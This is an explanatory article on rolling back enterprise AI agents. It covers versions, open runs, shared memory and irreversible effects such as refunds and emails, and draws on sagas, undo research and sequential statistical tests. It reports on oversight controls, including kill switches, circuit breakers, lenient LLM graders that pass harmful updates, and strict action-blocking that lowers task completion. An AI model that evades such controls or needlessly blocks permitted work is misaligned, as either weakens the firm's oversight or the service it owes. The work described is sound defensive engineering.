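# Rolling back enterprise AI agents and the actions that cannot be undone

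## How switching back an agent differs from switching back a program

An enterprise AI agent is software that a firm uses to carry out a business task by acting through other systems. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The model reads a request, picks a step and issues a tool call, which is an instruction for another system to read or change something, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. It then reads the result and picks the next step. AWS's *microVMs*, part of Amazon's cloud documentation, gives the example of a customer support agent that answers product questions, processes returns and passes complex cases to people.

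Firms revise their agents often, and some revisions make them worse. The usual remedy, borrowed from ordinary software, is to restore the earlier version. For an agent, a version rollback means returning live traffic to an earlier combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. This keeps the bad version from taking on new work, but it does not undo the refunds that version has paid, the emails it has sent, the customer records it has edited or the notes it has saved for later use.

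### What makes up a version

A version of a conventional program is mostly code, but a version of an agent includes several parts that are not code. *Define your agent*, from Claude developer Anthropic, lists the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before any task), the tools, the connectors to outside systems and packaged skills. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* adds memory settings, limits and the environment in which the agent runs. Permissions are also part of the version. AWS's best-practice guide *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping a change history of what each tool may do and of the thresholds at which the agent hands a case to a person. It also advises against treating a new prompt as low-risk because the code has stayed the same.

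Many agents also retrieve documents while they work, such as the current returns policy, and these shape their answers much as the prompt does. The documents are usually stored outside the agent, where someone can edit or delete them. On the cloud host DigitalOcean, customers can no longer roll back to an old version of an agent if they have deleted its document collections, according to the company's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents*.

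On Google's platform, only some settings create a new version when they change. A change to any other setting affects every version at once, as Google Cloud's *Manage revisions and traffic* explains, so switching back does not reverse it. Changing an agent's link to Google's Agent Gateway permanently retires all the agent's earlier versions, and a firm that wants one back has to deploy a fresh copy from the saved settings. It helps to check what a platform's version numbers cover before anything goes wrong.

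### How a version rollback works

The mechanism is simple. The platform stores each version of the agent as a snapshot that nobody can alter, and a movable label determines which snapshot handles incoming requests. *Cortex Agent versioning*, from the data platform company Snowflake, describes a typical arrangement in which the firm attaches the label "production" to version 4, finds a fault, and moves the label back to version 3. The applications that call the agent need no change because they still request "production".

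*Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) demonstrates an update and a rollback with an agent that sends support tickets to one of four teams. The test set had twenty tickets, five per team. Version 1 misrouted only one, a billing ticket. Version 2 added a rule to send any ticket mentioning usage or rate limits to the platform team. Because the product charged by usage, billing complaints also mentioned usage, and version 2 routed only two of the five billing tickets correctly. Callers then switched back to version 1 without deploying new software, and the billing score returned to four out of five.

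Five tickets are far too few to measure anything, but the tutorial shows the procedure well. Rollback looks complete in this demonstration because these were test tickets and no customer was waiting for an answer. In live use, the tickets that version 2 had misrouted would still be with the wrong team after the rollback.

Most advice on doing this well concerns preparation. AWS sets a target of restoring an earlier configuration in under five minutes and recommends a rehearsal every quarter. The team should restore a version it has explicitly marked as known-good, since the one immediately before the fault may have gone live only an hour earlier. New versions should start with 5–10% of traffic, so that a fault reaches few customers before someone notices it. Google's agent builder saves any unsaved work before it restores an older version, so the user can undo the rollback, or "revert a revert",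 as Google Cloud's *Versions* puts it. All of this advice applies to configuration, which the firm holds and can copy at will.

### Four things to revert

After a fault, the firm has to put right the agent's version, the runs still in progress, the persistent memory and the external effects. A version rollback restores only the version.

A run is one piece of work from beginning to end, such as a conversation with a customer or a claim that waits for a manager's approval. On the AWS platform, a session can last up to eight hours, and sessions that have already begun stay on the old version until they end. In a support-forum thread, *How to delete old runtime versions in agentcore*, one user had expected an update to take effect everywhere, but found open sessions still using the old version and wanted to terminate them immediately. The replies said there was no command for this. AWS now documents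 one; otherwise a session stops by default after 15 idle minutes or at the eight-hour limit. Moving the label therefore doesn't stop open runs, and someone has to remember to stop them separately.

Leaving runs on the version they started with prevents a new version from misreading results produced under the old one. In *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, van Dongen and Guardiani (2026) describe a fraud-checking agent that asks a tool for a risk score and receives 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is highly suspicious. Before the model reads the result, the firm deploys a new version whose scale runs from 0 to 100. The model reads the 8 with the new scale's description, takes the transaction for nearly clean and lets it through, without a crash or warning. Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend pinning every run to its original version, a feature their company, Restate, builds into its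 software.

In a rollback, though, pinning is a drawback because it keeps the faulty version working on every case it has already opened, and some agents wait weeks for a human approval. The firm can let those runs finish, cancel them, or move them to another version and accept some risk of the misreading that pinning prevents. Van Dongen and Guardiani allow for moving runs between versions, but as a deliberate operation that leaves a record.

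Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. AWS's *Memory* describes a service that extracts facts, summaries and user preferences from conversations and inserts the relevant ones into the model's context when a later session begins. A version of an agent specifies which store the agent uses and how, but the memories themselves are kept in the store, which several agents can share. A restored version connected to the same store will read whatever the faulty version wrote there.

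Platforms have begun to offer separate rollback for an agent's memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session produced each memory, and a way to restore earlier contents. Google's equivalent, announced in the forum post *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, reverts a memory to an identified earlier revision and allows 48 hours to recover a deleted one. The research system *ChronoMem* (2026) restores the whole memory to an earlier snapshot. A full restoration also discards the correct things that the agent has learned since, while reverting single entries works only if someone can find the bad ones. There is little research on the problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that these works concentrate more on accumulating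 and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback "the rarest capability" among the operations they examine.

External effects are changes outside the agent's own software, such as a payment, a delivered message or an altered record. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates them from what the agent knows by writing the agent's state at time *t* as a pair, (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E*ₜ is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and truncating the context always rolls it back. *W*ₜ is the set of changes that the agent's actions have made to the world. How much of it can be rolled back depends on the actions, which fall into classes of reversibility. The pair works for a single run, but an agent with persistent memory needs a further division, because a note in a separate store remains after the context that produced it is gone.

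In *Remediation*, an essay on what should follow an agent's mistake, Vanlightly notes that an email can't be undone because nobody can unread it. The firm can send the customer a correction, which is a compensating action (a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it), but the customer still has the first email. Vanlightly argues that firms should plan for repair separately from prevention, and should ask of each damaging action, before deployment, whether it can be undone and who would undo it.

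### Why the difference is one of degree

Ordinary programs leave lasting effects too. If a bug makes a billing program take money from accounts, reinstalling last week's release does not return it. Rolling back can also fail within a firm's own systems. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new release that starts compressing the data it saves to disk. The old release cannot read the compressed files, so rolling back after any have been saved would break the service. Amazon's engineers avoid such "one-way doors" by splitting the change into two steps, each of which can be reversed by itself. They first deploy a release that can read both formats but still writes the old one, usually wait a few days, and then deploy the release that writes the new format.

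*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes a much costlier case. In July 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital installed new order-handling code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using years before. The new code reused the setting that had once activated that function. When trading opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new code triggered the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

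While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made the problem worse by exposing the old function on those servers too. The system had no AI in it, and switching versions could not have cancelled the trades that had already gone through.

Working out what happened and repairing it is harder with an agent than with a conventional program. A conventional program follows branches that engineers wrote, so an engineer can read the code to work out what it must have done to each record. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. van Dongen and Guardiani point out that the branching takes place inside the model's reasoning rather than at a point in the code where an engineer could place a check. They also class calls to the model as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce a different output next time. Rerunning past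 requests through the faulty version may therefore fail to show which customers it wronged, so the firm needs a record of what the agent did in each case.

An agent's messages are also harder to correct. It words each one differently and may have promised different things to different people, so somebody has to read what it wrote. When a program sends everyone the same wrong sentence from a template, one correction works for all of them. An agent's actions can also affect several systems at once. A single refund conversation can reach a payment provider, an email service and the customer database, and restoring a backup of the database doesn't undo what happened in the other two.

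These differences are tendencies, and an agent with one tool and a fixed sequence of steps is close to being a program. Agents are also not more dangerous than programs in every respect, since few refund agents could do as much damage in a year as Knight's order router did before 10:30 one morning.

### An invented retailer

In this invented example, a retailer receives 500 customer contacts an hour. A faulty new version of its refund agent handles 10% of them for six hours, or 300 contacts. It wrongly grants refunds in 5% of those, issuing 15 refunds that average $80 and total $1,200. It also sends 15 confirmation emails, makes 15 edits to customer records and saves one note to memory that misstates the refund policy before the retailer rolls the version back.

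| | What the fault has left | After the version rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A faulty refund agent taking 50 contacts an hour | New contacts go to the earlier version |
| Runs in progress | Any conversations still open after six hours | They may continue on the faulty version until someone stops or moves them |
| Persistent memory | 1 false policy note | The note remains, and the earlier version can read it if it uses the same store |
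| External effects | 15 refunds, 15 emails, 15 record edits | All 45 remain |

The sum is small, partly because the new version had only a tenth of the traffic. With all the traffic, the same fault would have produced 150 wrong refunds and cost $12,000. Noticing the fault sooner would have helped more than switching back faster. If the rollback takes the full five minutes that AWS allows, about four more customers reach the faulty version, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance of another wrong refund. Noticing the fault an hour sooner would have prevented two or three wrong refunds.

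After the first hour, it was hard to tell whether the retailer should stop the new version. It had only 50 contacts and perhaps two or three bad refunds to judge by, and a firm that halts a new version after two mistakes will also halt many good ones. The retailer also has to decide how to stop. If it only redirects new contacts, the agent can still use the refund tool in conversations already under way, unless the retailer also has a kill switch, a control that stops the agent or one of its capabilities at once. To repair the damage, the retailer has to find the 15 bad cases among the 300, then decide whether it makes sense to ask a customer for $80 back after confirming the refund in writing. And if the earlier version, which now takes every contact, is unsafe to use while the false note remains in memory, the retailer has to know who else can handle 500 customers an hour.

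## Theory of which actions can be undone

Databases had an exact form of undo long before there were agents. A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or have no effect at all. In a bank transfer, for example, the database must not take $80 from one account without adding it to the other. While a transaction runs, the database usually locks the records it touches so that other transactions can't use them, and saves the old values in a log. If anything fails, the database aborts the transaction by writing the old values back. Otherwise it commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent and releases the locks. An abort restores the earlier state exactly because no other transaction has been able to use the new values.

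When a job takes hours, its locks can keep shorter jobs waiting for a long time. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gives the examples of producing monthly bank statements and processing insurance claims. Long jobs also run into more deadlocks, in which transactions wait for records locked by one another. According to an analysis the paper cites, the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size means sixteen times as many deadlocks.

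### Sagas and compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting up the long transaction. A saga is a long job divided into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits by itself and releases its locks at once. For each step the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C₁ for T₁ and so on, to offset what the step did. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

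- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

Suppose a customer wants seats on five flights and the fourth booking fails. Then *j* is 3, and the system cancels the third booking, then the second, then the first. The last step normally needs no compensation, because the saga is complete once that step commits.

Cancelling a booking is different from restoring the database. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and the saga adds one, making 41. Before the saga fails, another customer books, making 42. Writing back the old value of 40 would wipe out that customer's reservation, so the compensation subtracts one instead, leaving the correct count of 41 rather than the original 40.

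Other people may also have acted on the booking while it stood. If it took the last seat, someone may have seen a full flight and bought a ticket elsewhere, and cancelling the booking doesn't undo that purchase. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that releasing locks early exposes a saga's partial results to other sagas.

The retailer's refund agent works much like a saga if it pays the refund, edits the order and then sends the confirmation. But sagas were meant for jobs that stop halfway, and in the retailer's 15 bad cases every step worked but the decision to refund was wrong. Because no error started the compensations, somebody has to discover the mistake and start them by hand, perhaps hours later, when more people have relied on the result.

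### Undo after people have read the results

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server with an undo function for the staff who run it. If an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly, the server can lose good mail for hours before anyone notices. Restoring a backup brings back the old settings but loses all the mail that has arrived since. Their system instead works in three stages:

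1. **Rewind:** the operator returns the whole server to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair:** the operator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs it.
3. **Replay:** the system repeats every delivery and every user's action since the snapshot, this time on the repaired server.

Replay works because the system logs what users asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting data. A message that the bad filter threw away therefore reaches the inbox during replay.

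Problems arise when the repaired filter removes or changes messages that people have already read. The system records what each user originally saw and compares it with the result of the replay. It ignores mail that newly appears, but if something the user had seen is missing or different, it usually adds a message to the mailbox apologising and explaining the change. The user may also have acted on the old contents, for instance by deleting a message after reading it. If the contents have since changed, the system cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide what to do.

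Rejected mail gets stricter treatment. Once the server has told a sender that a message failed, the replay must not deliver it, because nobody knows what the sender did next. Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final rejection, typically by four hours, and meanwhile tell the sender that the server is still trying. An operator who fixes the fault within that time can deliver the mail without contradicting what the server told the sender.

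This case was close to ideal for undo because one organisation controlled the server, its storage and the log of every request. It still needed apologies and a waiting period to deal with people outside the organisation. A retailer whose agent has used a payment provider and written to customers controls much less.

### How recent papers classify an agent's actions

*Revisable by Design* separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world, and classifies actions by their effect on the world. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but it is compensable because the customer can cancel and pay a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

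The paper calls its harmless class "idempotent", which is confusing because the word normally describes an operation that has the same effect however often it runs. Setting a customer's address to a given value is idempotent in that sense, but it can change the stored address.

*Revisable by Design* also proves that no algorithm can avoid the work of compensating for an action that turns out to conflict with what the user wants. If the action was irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes. In practice, a better model can make fewer mistakes, but it can't make a past mistake easier to undo, whereas a payment tool with a cancel function can.

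*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five levels and suggests a rule for each. If an action has no effect (R0), the agent acts freely. If the agent can restore the earlier state (R1), it acts and then notifies someone. If the action is compensable at a known, limited cost (R2), the agent asks first or draws on a pre-approved budget. If recovery would need another person or an outside process (R3), it asks every time. If the action is irreversible (R4), the agent never acts on its own.

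Exact restoration is possible only under three strict conditions: someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent's side already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An aborted database transaction meets all three. A cancelled flight booking fails the third if another customer saw the seat as taken.

The papers disagree on how to classify messages and payments. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensable, since a cancellation message can follow it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, both treat email as irreversible.

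| | Sent message | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisable by Design* | Compensable, by a correction | Irreversible once settled |
| Yang and colleagues | Compensable, by a cancellation message | Irreversible once settled |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Irreversible | Transfers are irreversible; refundable purchases are reversible at a cost |
| *CoAgent* | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Irreversible if it was meant to give content to an outsider | The existence of a refund function does not by itself make it compensable |

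Much of the disagreement over whether an email can be undone comes from using different tests. The test in *Revisable by Design* is whether a further action can produce an acceptable result, while Waghmare and Sufi's is whether anyone can take the information back. Both tests are reasonable, and which one matters depends on the email. A correction works fairly well if the first message gave the wrong delivery date, but does almost nothing if it sent one customer's home address to another.

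### Why a fixed label per tool can mislead

Labeling each tool in advance as safe or unsafe for the agent to use can't separate actions that can be undone from those that can't. For example, "send email" covers both a message still in the queue, which the retailer can delete, and one that the customer read this morning.

Waghmare and Sufi found how much such labels depend on assumptions when they checked the ones they had drafted for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels. Another 67 were more severe and six were milder. Some of the differences arose from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. The protocol's own labels are even less informative,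 because they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but not as compensable.

Undoing an agent's action can erase work that other people did afterward, even when nothing has left the firm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A merge, which takes out only the agent's edit, kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. In a similar test with a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check for the original state would have passed despite the lost row.

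Cost is harder still to put into a label. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the label with a score from 0 to 1. A compensable action scores

φ = *w* × (1 − *w*ₗₒₛₛ),

where *w* is the rule-writer's confidence in the rule and *w*ₗₒₛₛ is a weight for what the compensation loses, such as a cancellation fee. With full confidence and a loss weight of 0.25, the score is 0.75. This is below their threshold of 0.80, so the system refuses the action. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step.

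The score makes the assumptions visible, but it can miss differences in the size and number of losses. Each type of loss has one weight, so a $20 fee and a $2,000 fee count the same unless the rule-writer separates them. The weakest step determines the score, so a thousand refunds score no worse than one, although they are much harder to recover.

A partial answer is to label each action when the agent takes it. Kang and colleagues allow a rule to count an action as reversible only while some condition holds, such as an order not having shipped yet. Waghmare and Sufi let a firm lower the label for a private file edit if the system first confirms that it has saved the old version. In *CoAgent*, each tool has a "prepare" step that saves whatever a reversal would need, an "exec" step that makes the change and a "reverse" step that undoes it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool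 copies its structure and contents. None of these methods identifies who will read or rely on the change afterwards.

### Postponing the commit point

A firm can delay an action's commit point, the moment after which it can no longer withdraw the action on its own, instead of predicting whether it can undo the action. An email system can hold each message for ten minutes. A database can use soft deletion, which hides a record but erases it only after, say, thirty days. A payment system can record a refund as pending and pay it out later. Until the delay ends, the firm can cancel the email or the refund without asking anyone.

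Mohammadi and colleagues built a system that combines such delays with compensation. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, possibly for a fee. The system holds the email until the whole task has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

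One experiment compared two ways of handling 500 emails that should never have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated information. A saga, which sends first and compensates afterwards, sent 400 of them. Holding the emails until the task committed stopped all 500, and in a separate check this method still delivered all 500 valid emails. The result depends on labeling tools correctly. When the email tool was deliberately misclassified, 300 of the invalid emails were sent.

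This kind of delay would not have stopped the retailer's 15 wrong refunds, because the system holds an email only until the task finishes without error, and those refunds did. Mohammadi and colleagues leave judging whether a decision is right to a separate check that the firm can add before the commit. *Cordon (2026)* builds in such a check, holding external effects until the system has examined the whole task, including the agent's authority and the rules the task must satisfy. *Agentic Transaction (2026)* similarly defines a task that commits only if it meets its conditions. These designs would catch a wrong refund if someone had correctly written the refund policy into the conditions.

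Otherwise the delay has to last until a person notices. The retailer's faulty version issued 2.5 wrong refunds an hour, 15 in all, before someone noticed. Holding each refund for half an hour would have let the retailer cancel one of them, four hours about ten, and six hours all 15. The retailer would have had to hold the confirmation emails as well, since a customer who has already read that $80 is coming will not think of the refund as pending.

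Everyone who was owed a refund would also have waited six hours. That delay may be acceptable for refunds, which customers often expect to take days, but a password reset that took six hours would be useless. A delay can also hold up the agent's own work. The agent receives confirmation only that the email is queued, so it can't take a next step that depends on the customer having received it. If several tasks need the same record, a stalled task can keep the others waiting until it times out.

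Refusing all risky actions can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. Kang and colleagues tested their system, which blocks any action without a good enough way to undo it, on simulated customer service tasks with six models. Average scores fell for five of the models on retail tasks but rose for four on airline tasks. The scores measure whether the agent completed the task properly, not how much harm the system prevented. The retail results suggest that much ordinary retail work consists of actions a strict rule would block.

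Delay also raises the question of how long to keep the data needed to reverse an action. *CoAgent* deletes its saved data when the task commits, on the grounds that no undo will follow, but the retailer needed its saved data hours after each task had finished. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that when someone later finds a bad record, the firm can list the effects it has to compensate for. Only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

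### The retailer's effects, classified

The same refund appears twice in this table because its class changes when the money leaves.

| Effect | Class | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund still pending | Reversible | None needed; the retailer cancels it | A log entry, and a broken promise if the confirmation has gone out |
| 15 refunds paid, $1,200 in total | Compensable, but only with the customer's cooperation | Ask for the $80 back | Two entries on the customer's statement, or a loss where the customer declines |
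| 15 confirmation emails | Irreversible | Send a correction | The first email, and anything the customer did because of it |
| 15 edits to customer records | Reversible if the retailer has the old values and nobody has used the new ones | Restore the changed fields and keep later edits | Any decision that someone based on the wrong entry |
| 1 false note in memory | Reversible as stored data | Delete or correct the note | Answers that the agent has given because of it |

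The record edits and the memory note are the easiest repairs in the table, provided that the retailer can find them. Whether to recover the refunds is a matter of judgement. Fifteen requests for $80 take staff time and may annoy customers, so the retailer could sensibly write the money off even though a compensating action exists. Whether the confirmation email entitles the customer to keep the money is a separate, legal question.

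The compensations also affect one another. A correction saying "we issued this refund by mistake" is premature until the retailer has decided whether to ask for the money back. Running the saga's compensations in strict reverse order would send that correction first, because the email was the last step.

### Compensations that fail

A compensation can itself fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem considered one with a bug that makes it fail every time it runs, so the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. They suggested writing a second version of the compensation by a different method, or having a programmer repair it by hand, which they called inelegant but practical. The saga holds no locks in the meantime, so other work can continue, but it may use the wrong data.

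*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution (2026)* points out that a compensation has its own permissions and dependencies. An agent allowed to issue refunds may not be allowed to reverse one by charging the card. It may also be unclear whether the compensation worked. If the payment provider returns an error, the charge may have failed, or it may have gone through before the connection broke. Trying again could charge the customer twice unless the provider uses an idempotency key to recognise the repeated request. The provider has to do this check, so the agent's own records can't replace it.

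Some systems ask a language model to choose the compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) (2026)* criticises this because the model can pick the wrong operation or pass it the wrong details. A compensation with the wrong order number would harm a sixteenth customer and leave the original error in place. Even simple reversals can fail. Yang and colleagues' system restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it.

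When a task has two irreversible effects, no ordering of the steps can guarantee that either both happen or neither does. If the system releases a refund and the email provider then fails permanently, the customer has the money but no explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software running on top of the tools can't prevent this unless the providers themselves support a joint commit, which ordinary email servers and many payment interfaces don't. Their system retries a limited number of times, then stops and gives an operator a record of which effects went out and which didn't.

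### Agents whose actions interleave

Suppose the refund agent marks an order as refunded, and a second agent, which manages stock, infers that the goods are coming back and offers them for sale. Correcting the order record doesn't withdraw the offer, and another customer may already have accepted it. A saga's compensations cover only its own steps, so if the stock agent's work is a separate saga, cancelling the refund doesn't undo that work. This prevents one correction from setting off a long chain of others, but the stock agent's decision stands even though the refund it was based on has been cancelled.

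An undo can also reverse the wrong change when an agent's changes are interleaved with another contributor's. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a change in Git, which keeps the history of a set of files, and then another contributor saved one. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the contributor's entry from the history and left the agent's.

Mohammadi and colleagues deal with interleaving by making agents commit in order. Each transaction T has a position in time, *e*(T), and each record *r* has a marker, frontier(*r*), which advances only when all earlier work on that record has finished. T may commit only when

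frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(T) for every record *r* that it has read or may change.

If an earlier transaction changes something that a later one has read, the later one starts again with the new value. In a simulation, four agents worked on the same retail orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Locking the order only during each call allowed about five conflicts per run, while the transaction-ordering rule allowed none.

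The rule covers only work that passes through the system, so it does not cover an employee's edits to the order in another program, or anything done by a supplier's agent or a customer who has read the email. It also settles the sequence of work before the commit, but the retailer found its mistake after the stock agent's offer had committed. The retailer would have to trace which later actions relied on each wrong refund and decide case by case which to reverse.

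## Statistical rules and human judgement for pausing or reverting an agent

The longer a faulty agent runs, the more refunds, messages and later decisions the firm has to trace. Stopping it early limits that work, but after the first hour the retailer had only two or three wrong refunds to judge by. Before a rollout, the firm needs to decide how much evidence justifies a stop and whether software or a person will act on it.

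### What firms watch and when they find out

A guardrail metric is a measure that a firm watches during a rollout. If it worsens, the new version is paused or reverted. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests task success, tool errors, policy violations, escalations, resource use and effects on users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds data leaks and unusual patterns of tool calls. The times below are rough estimates for a firm like the retailer.

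| Metric | What it counts | When the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-action rate | Refunds or edits that the firm's policy did not justify | Minutes if someone checks each one, days or weeks if an audit finds them |
| Reversals by staff | Agent decisions that an employee overturns | Hours to days, and only for cases an employee sees |
| Escalations | Cases the agent hands to a person | At once |
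| Complaints | Customers who object | Hours to weeks |
| Policy breaches | Actions the firm forbids outright | At once if software can check the rule, later if someone has to read the message |
| Tool errors | Failed calls to other systems | At once |
| Cost | Model use and money paid out | Minutes to a day |

The fastest metrics would not have shown the retailer's fault. All 15 wrong refunds went through without a tool error, and customers who received $80 they weren't owed had little reason to complain. Escalations may even have fallen if the agent was approving requests it should have passed to a person.

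*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages prediction models rather than agents. The system checks incoming data immediately, but because the correct answers arrive later, it measures accuracy only up to the point where they are available. Without that limit, a firm can mistake errors it hasn't found yet for good performance.

A firm can evaluate updates sooner by having a language model grade each decision, but a lenient grader can let harmful updates through, and more data won't fix that. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful, with a grader that overrated each update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of the series, whether the grader scored 5,000 cases per update or 80,000. Checking the grader against a trusted review on a separate sample stopped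 every harmful update, but with 5,000 cases it also rejected about a third of the good ones.

### Hard limits and comparisons

A firm gains nothing by waiting for a second case when an agent sends one customer's address to another or pays a refund far above its authority. It can set hard limits for such events and enforce them with a circuit breaker, a control that automatically blocks a type of action once a limit is crossed. Lonkar keeps these limits separate from the statistical measures so that good average results can't make up for a forbidden action.

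Hard limits work best on things that software can check exactly, such as an amount or a recipient. A classifier that checks each message and wrongly flags one in a thousand would stop a sound agent about every two hours at 500 contacts an hour. Limits on totals also miss slow faults. A cap of $1,000 an hour on refunds would not have stopped a version that paid out $200 an hour in error.

Most other metrics need a comparison with the old version, because it makes mistakes too. In a canary test, the new version handles a small, randomly chosen share of traffic while the old version handles the rest. A holiday rush or a failing payment provider then affects both versions.

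Comparing averages may miss a harmful change. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) uses the example of the delay between pressing play on Netflix and the video starting. Two versions of the software can have the same average delay even though one makes a few viewers wait far longer, so the paper compares the whole distribution of delays. Similarly, a refund agent that slightly underpays most customers and greatly overpays a few could look normal on average.

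### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose that 1% of contacts normally end in a wrong refund, and 5% do under a faulty version. The retailer could halt the new version whenever it makes two wrong refunds in an hour. At 50 contacts an hour, this rule would catch the faulty version in its first hour about 72% of the time. But a sound version has a 9% chance of triggering the rule in any hour. The rule would halt 43% of sound versions within six hours and 89% within a day.

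Ordinary statistical tests have the same problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the firm runs it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. If staff run it every hour and act on the first alarm, each check is another chance to flag a sound version by mistake. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as checking continues, and cites simulations in which it exceeded 50%. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix check repeatedly because they wanted to find faults early.

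A sequential test is a statistical test that keeps false alarms within a set rate even when someone checks the results continuously. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed such tests for dashboards where firms compare two versions of a product and may end the test at any moment. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated data with no real effect and checked it after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, while the sequential tests stayed below that rate.

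It helps to think of a sequential test as a bet that the new version is faulty. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1. Each wrong refund multiplies the money by 5, since wrong refunds are five times as common under a faulty version. Each correct contact multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the version is sound, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1.

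In a fair game, a player who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-90 chance of ever reaching $90, however often they check the balance. If the agent version is faulty, the player's balance tends to grow.

### Wald's test on the refund agent

The statistician Abraham Wald published the standard form of this test in the 1940s. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying. For the retailer, the score starts at zero and changes after each contact:

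- a wrong refund adds ln(0.05/0.01) = ln 5, about 1.609
- a correct contact subtracts ln(0.99/0.95), about 0.041

The retailer chooses a false-alarm rate α of 1% and a miss rate β of 10%. It halts the version if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 90, about 4.5. It clears the version if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), about −2.3. Three wrong refunds in the first ten contacts would halt the version, as would four in the first 50. No wrong refunds in the first 56 contacts would clear it.

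Under the faulty version, the score rises by 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041, or about 0.0413 per contact. The average number of contacts before a decision is therefore roughly

(0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 2.3) / 0.0413 ≈ 93.

At 50 contacts an hour, that takes about two hours, in which the retailer would have made about five wrong refunds instead of the actual 15. The true average is somewhat higher because a wrong refund usually pushes the score past the threshold rather than exactly to it.

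*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to agents before release, where each trial costs money. Wald's test needs the fewest trials on average of any test with the same error rates. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary test needs about 109 trials to tell an agent that passes 90% of the time from one that passes 80%. Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 trials if the agent being tested is the one that passes 90%.

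Wald's test assumes that the error rate stays the same. An agent can go wrong later, for instance when someone edits the returns policy it retrieves, and by then the test may already have cleared the agent. A running-sum test, known as CUSUM, deals with this by never letting the score drop below zero, so that earlier good results can't hide a new fault. It will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so the firm has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms.

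### When errors come to light days later

If the retailer recognises each wrong refund immediately, the new version's share of traffic has little effect on the total harm. If the new version handled all 500 contacts an hour, the test would take about 11 minutes instead of two hours, but the version would still make about five wrong refunds.

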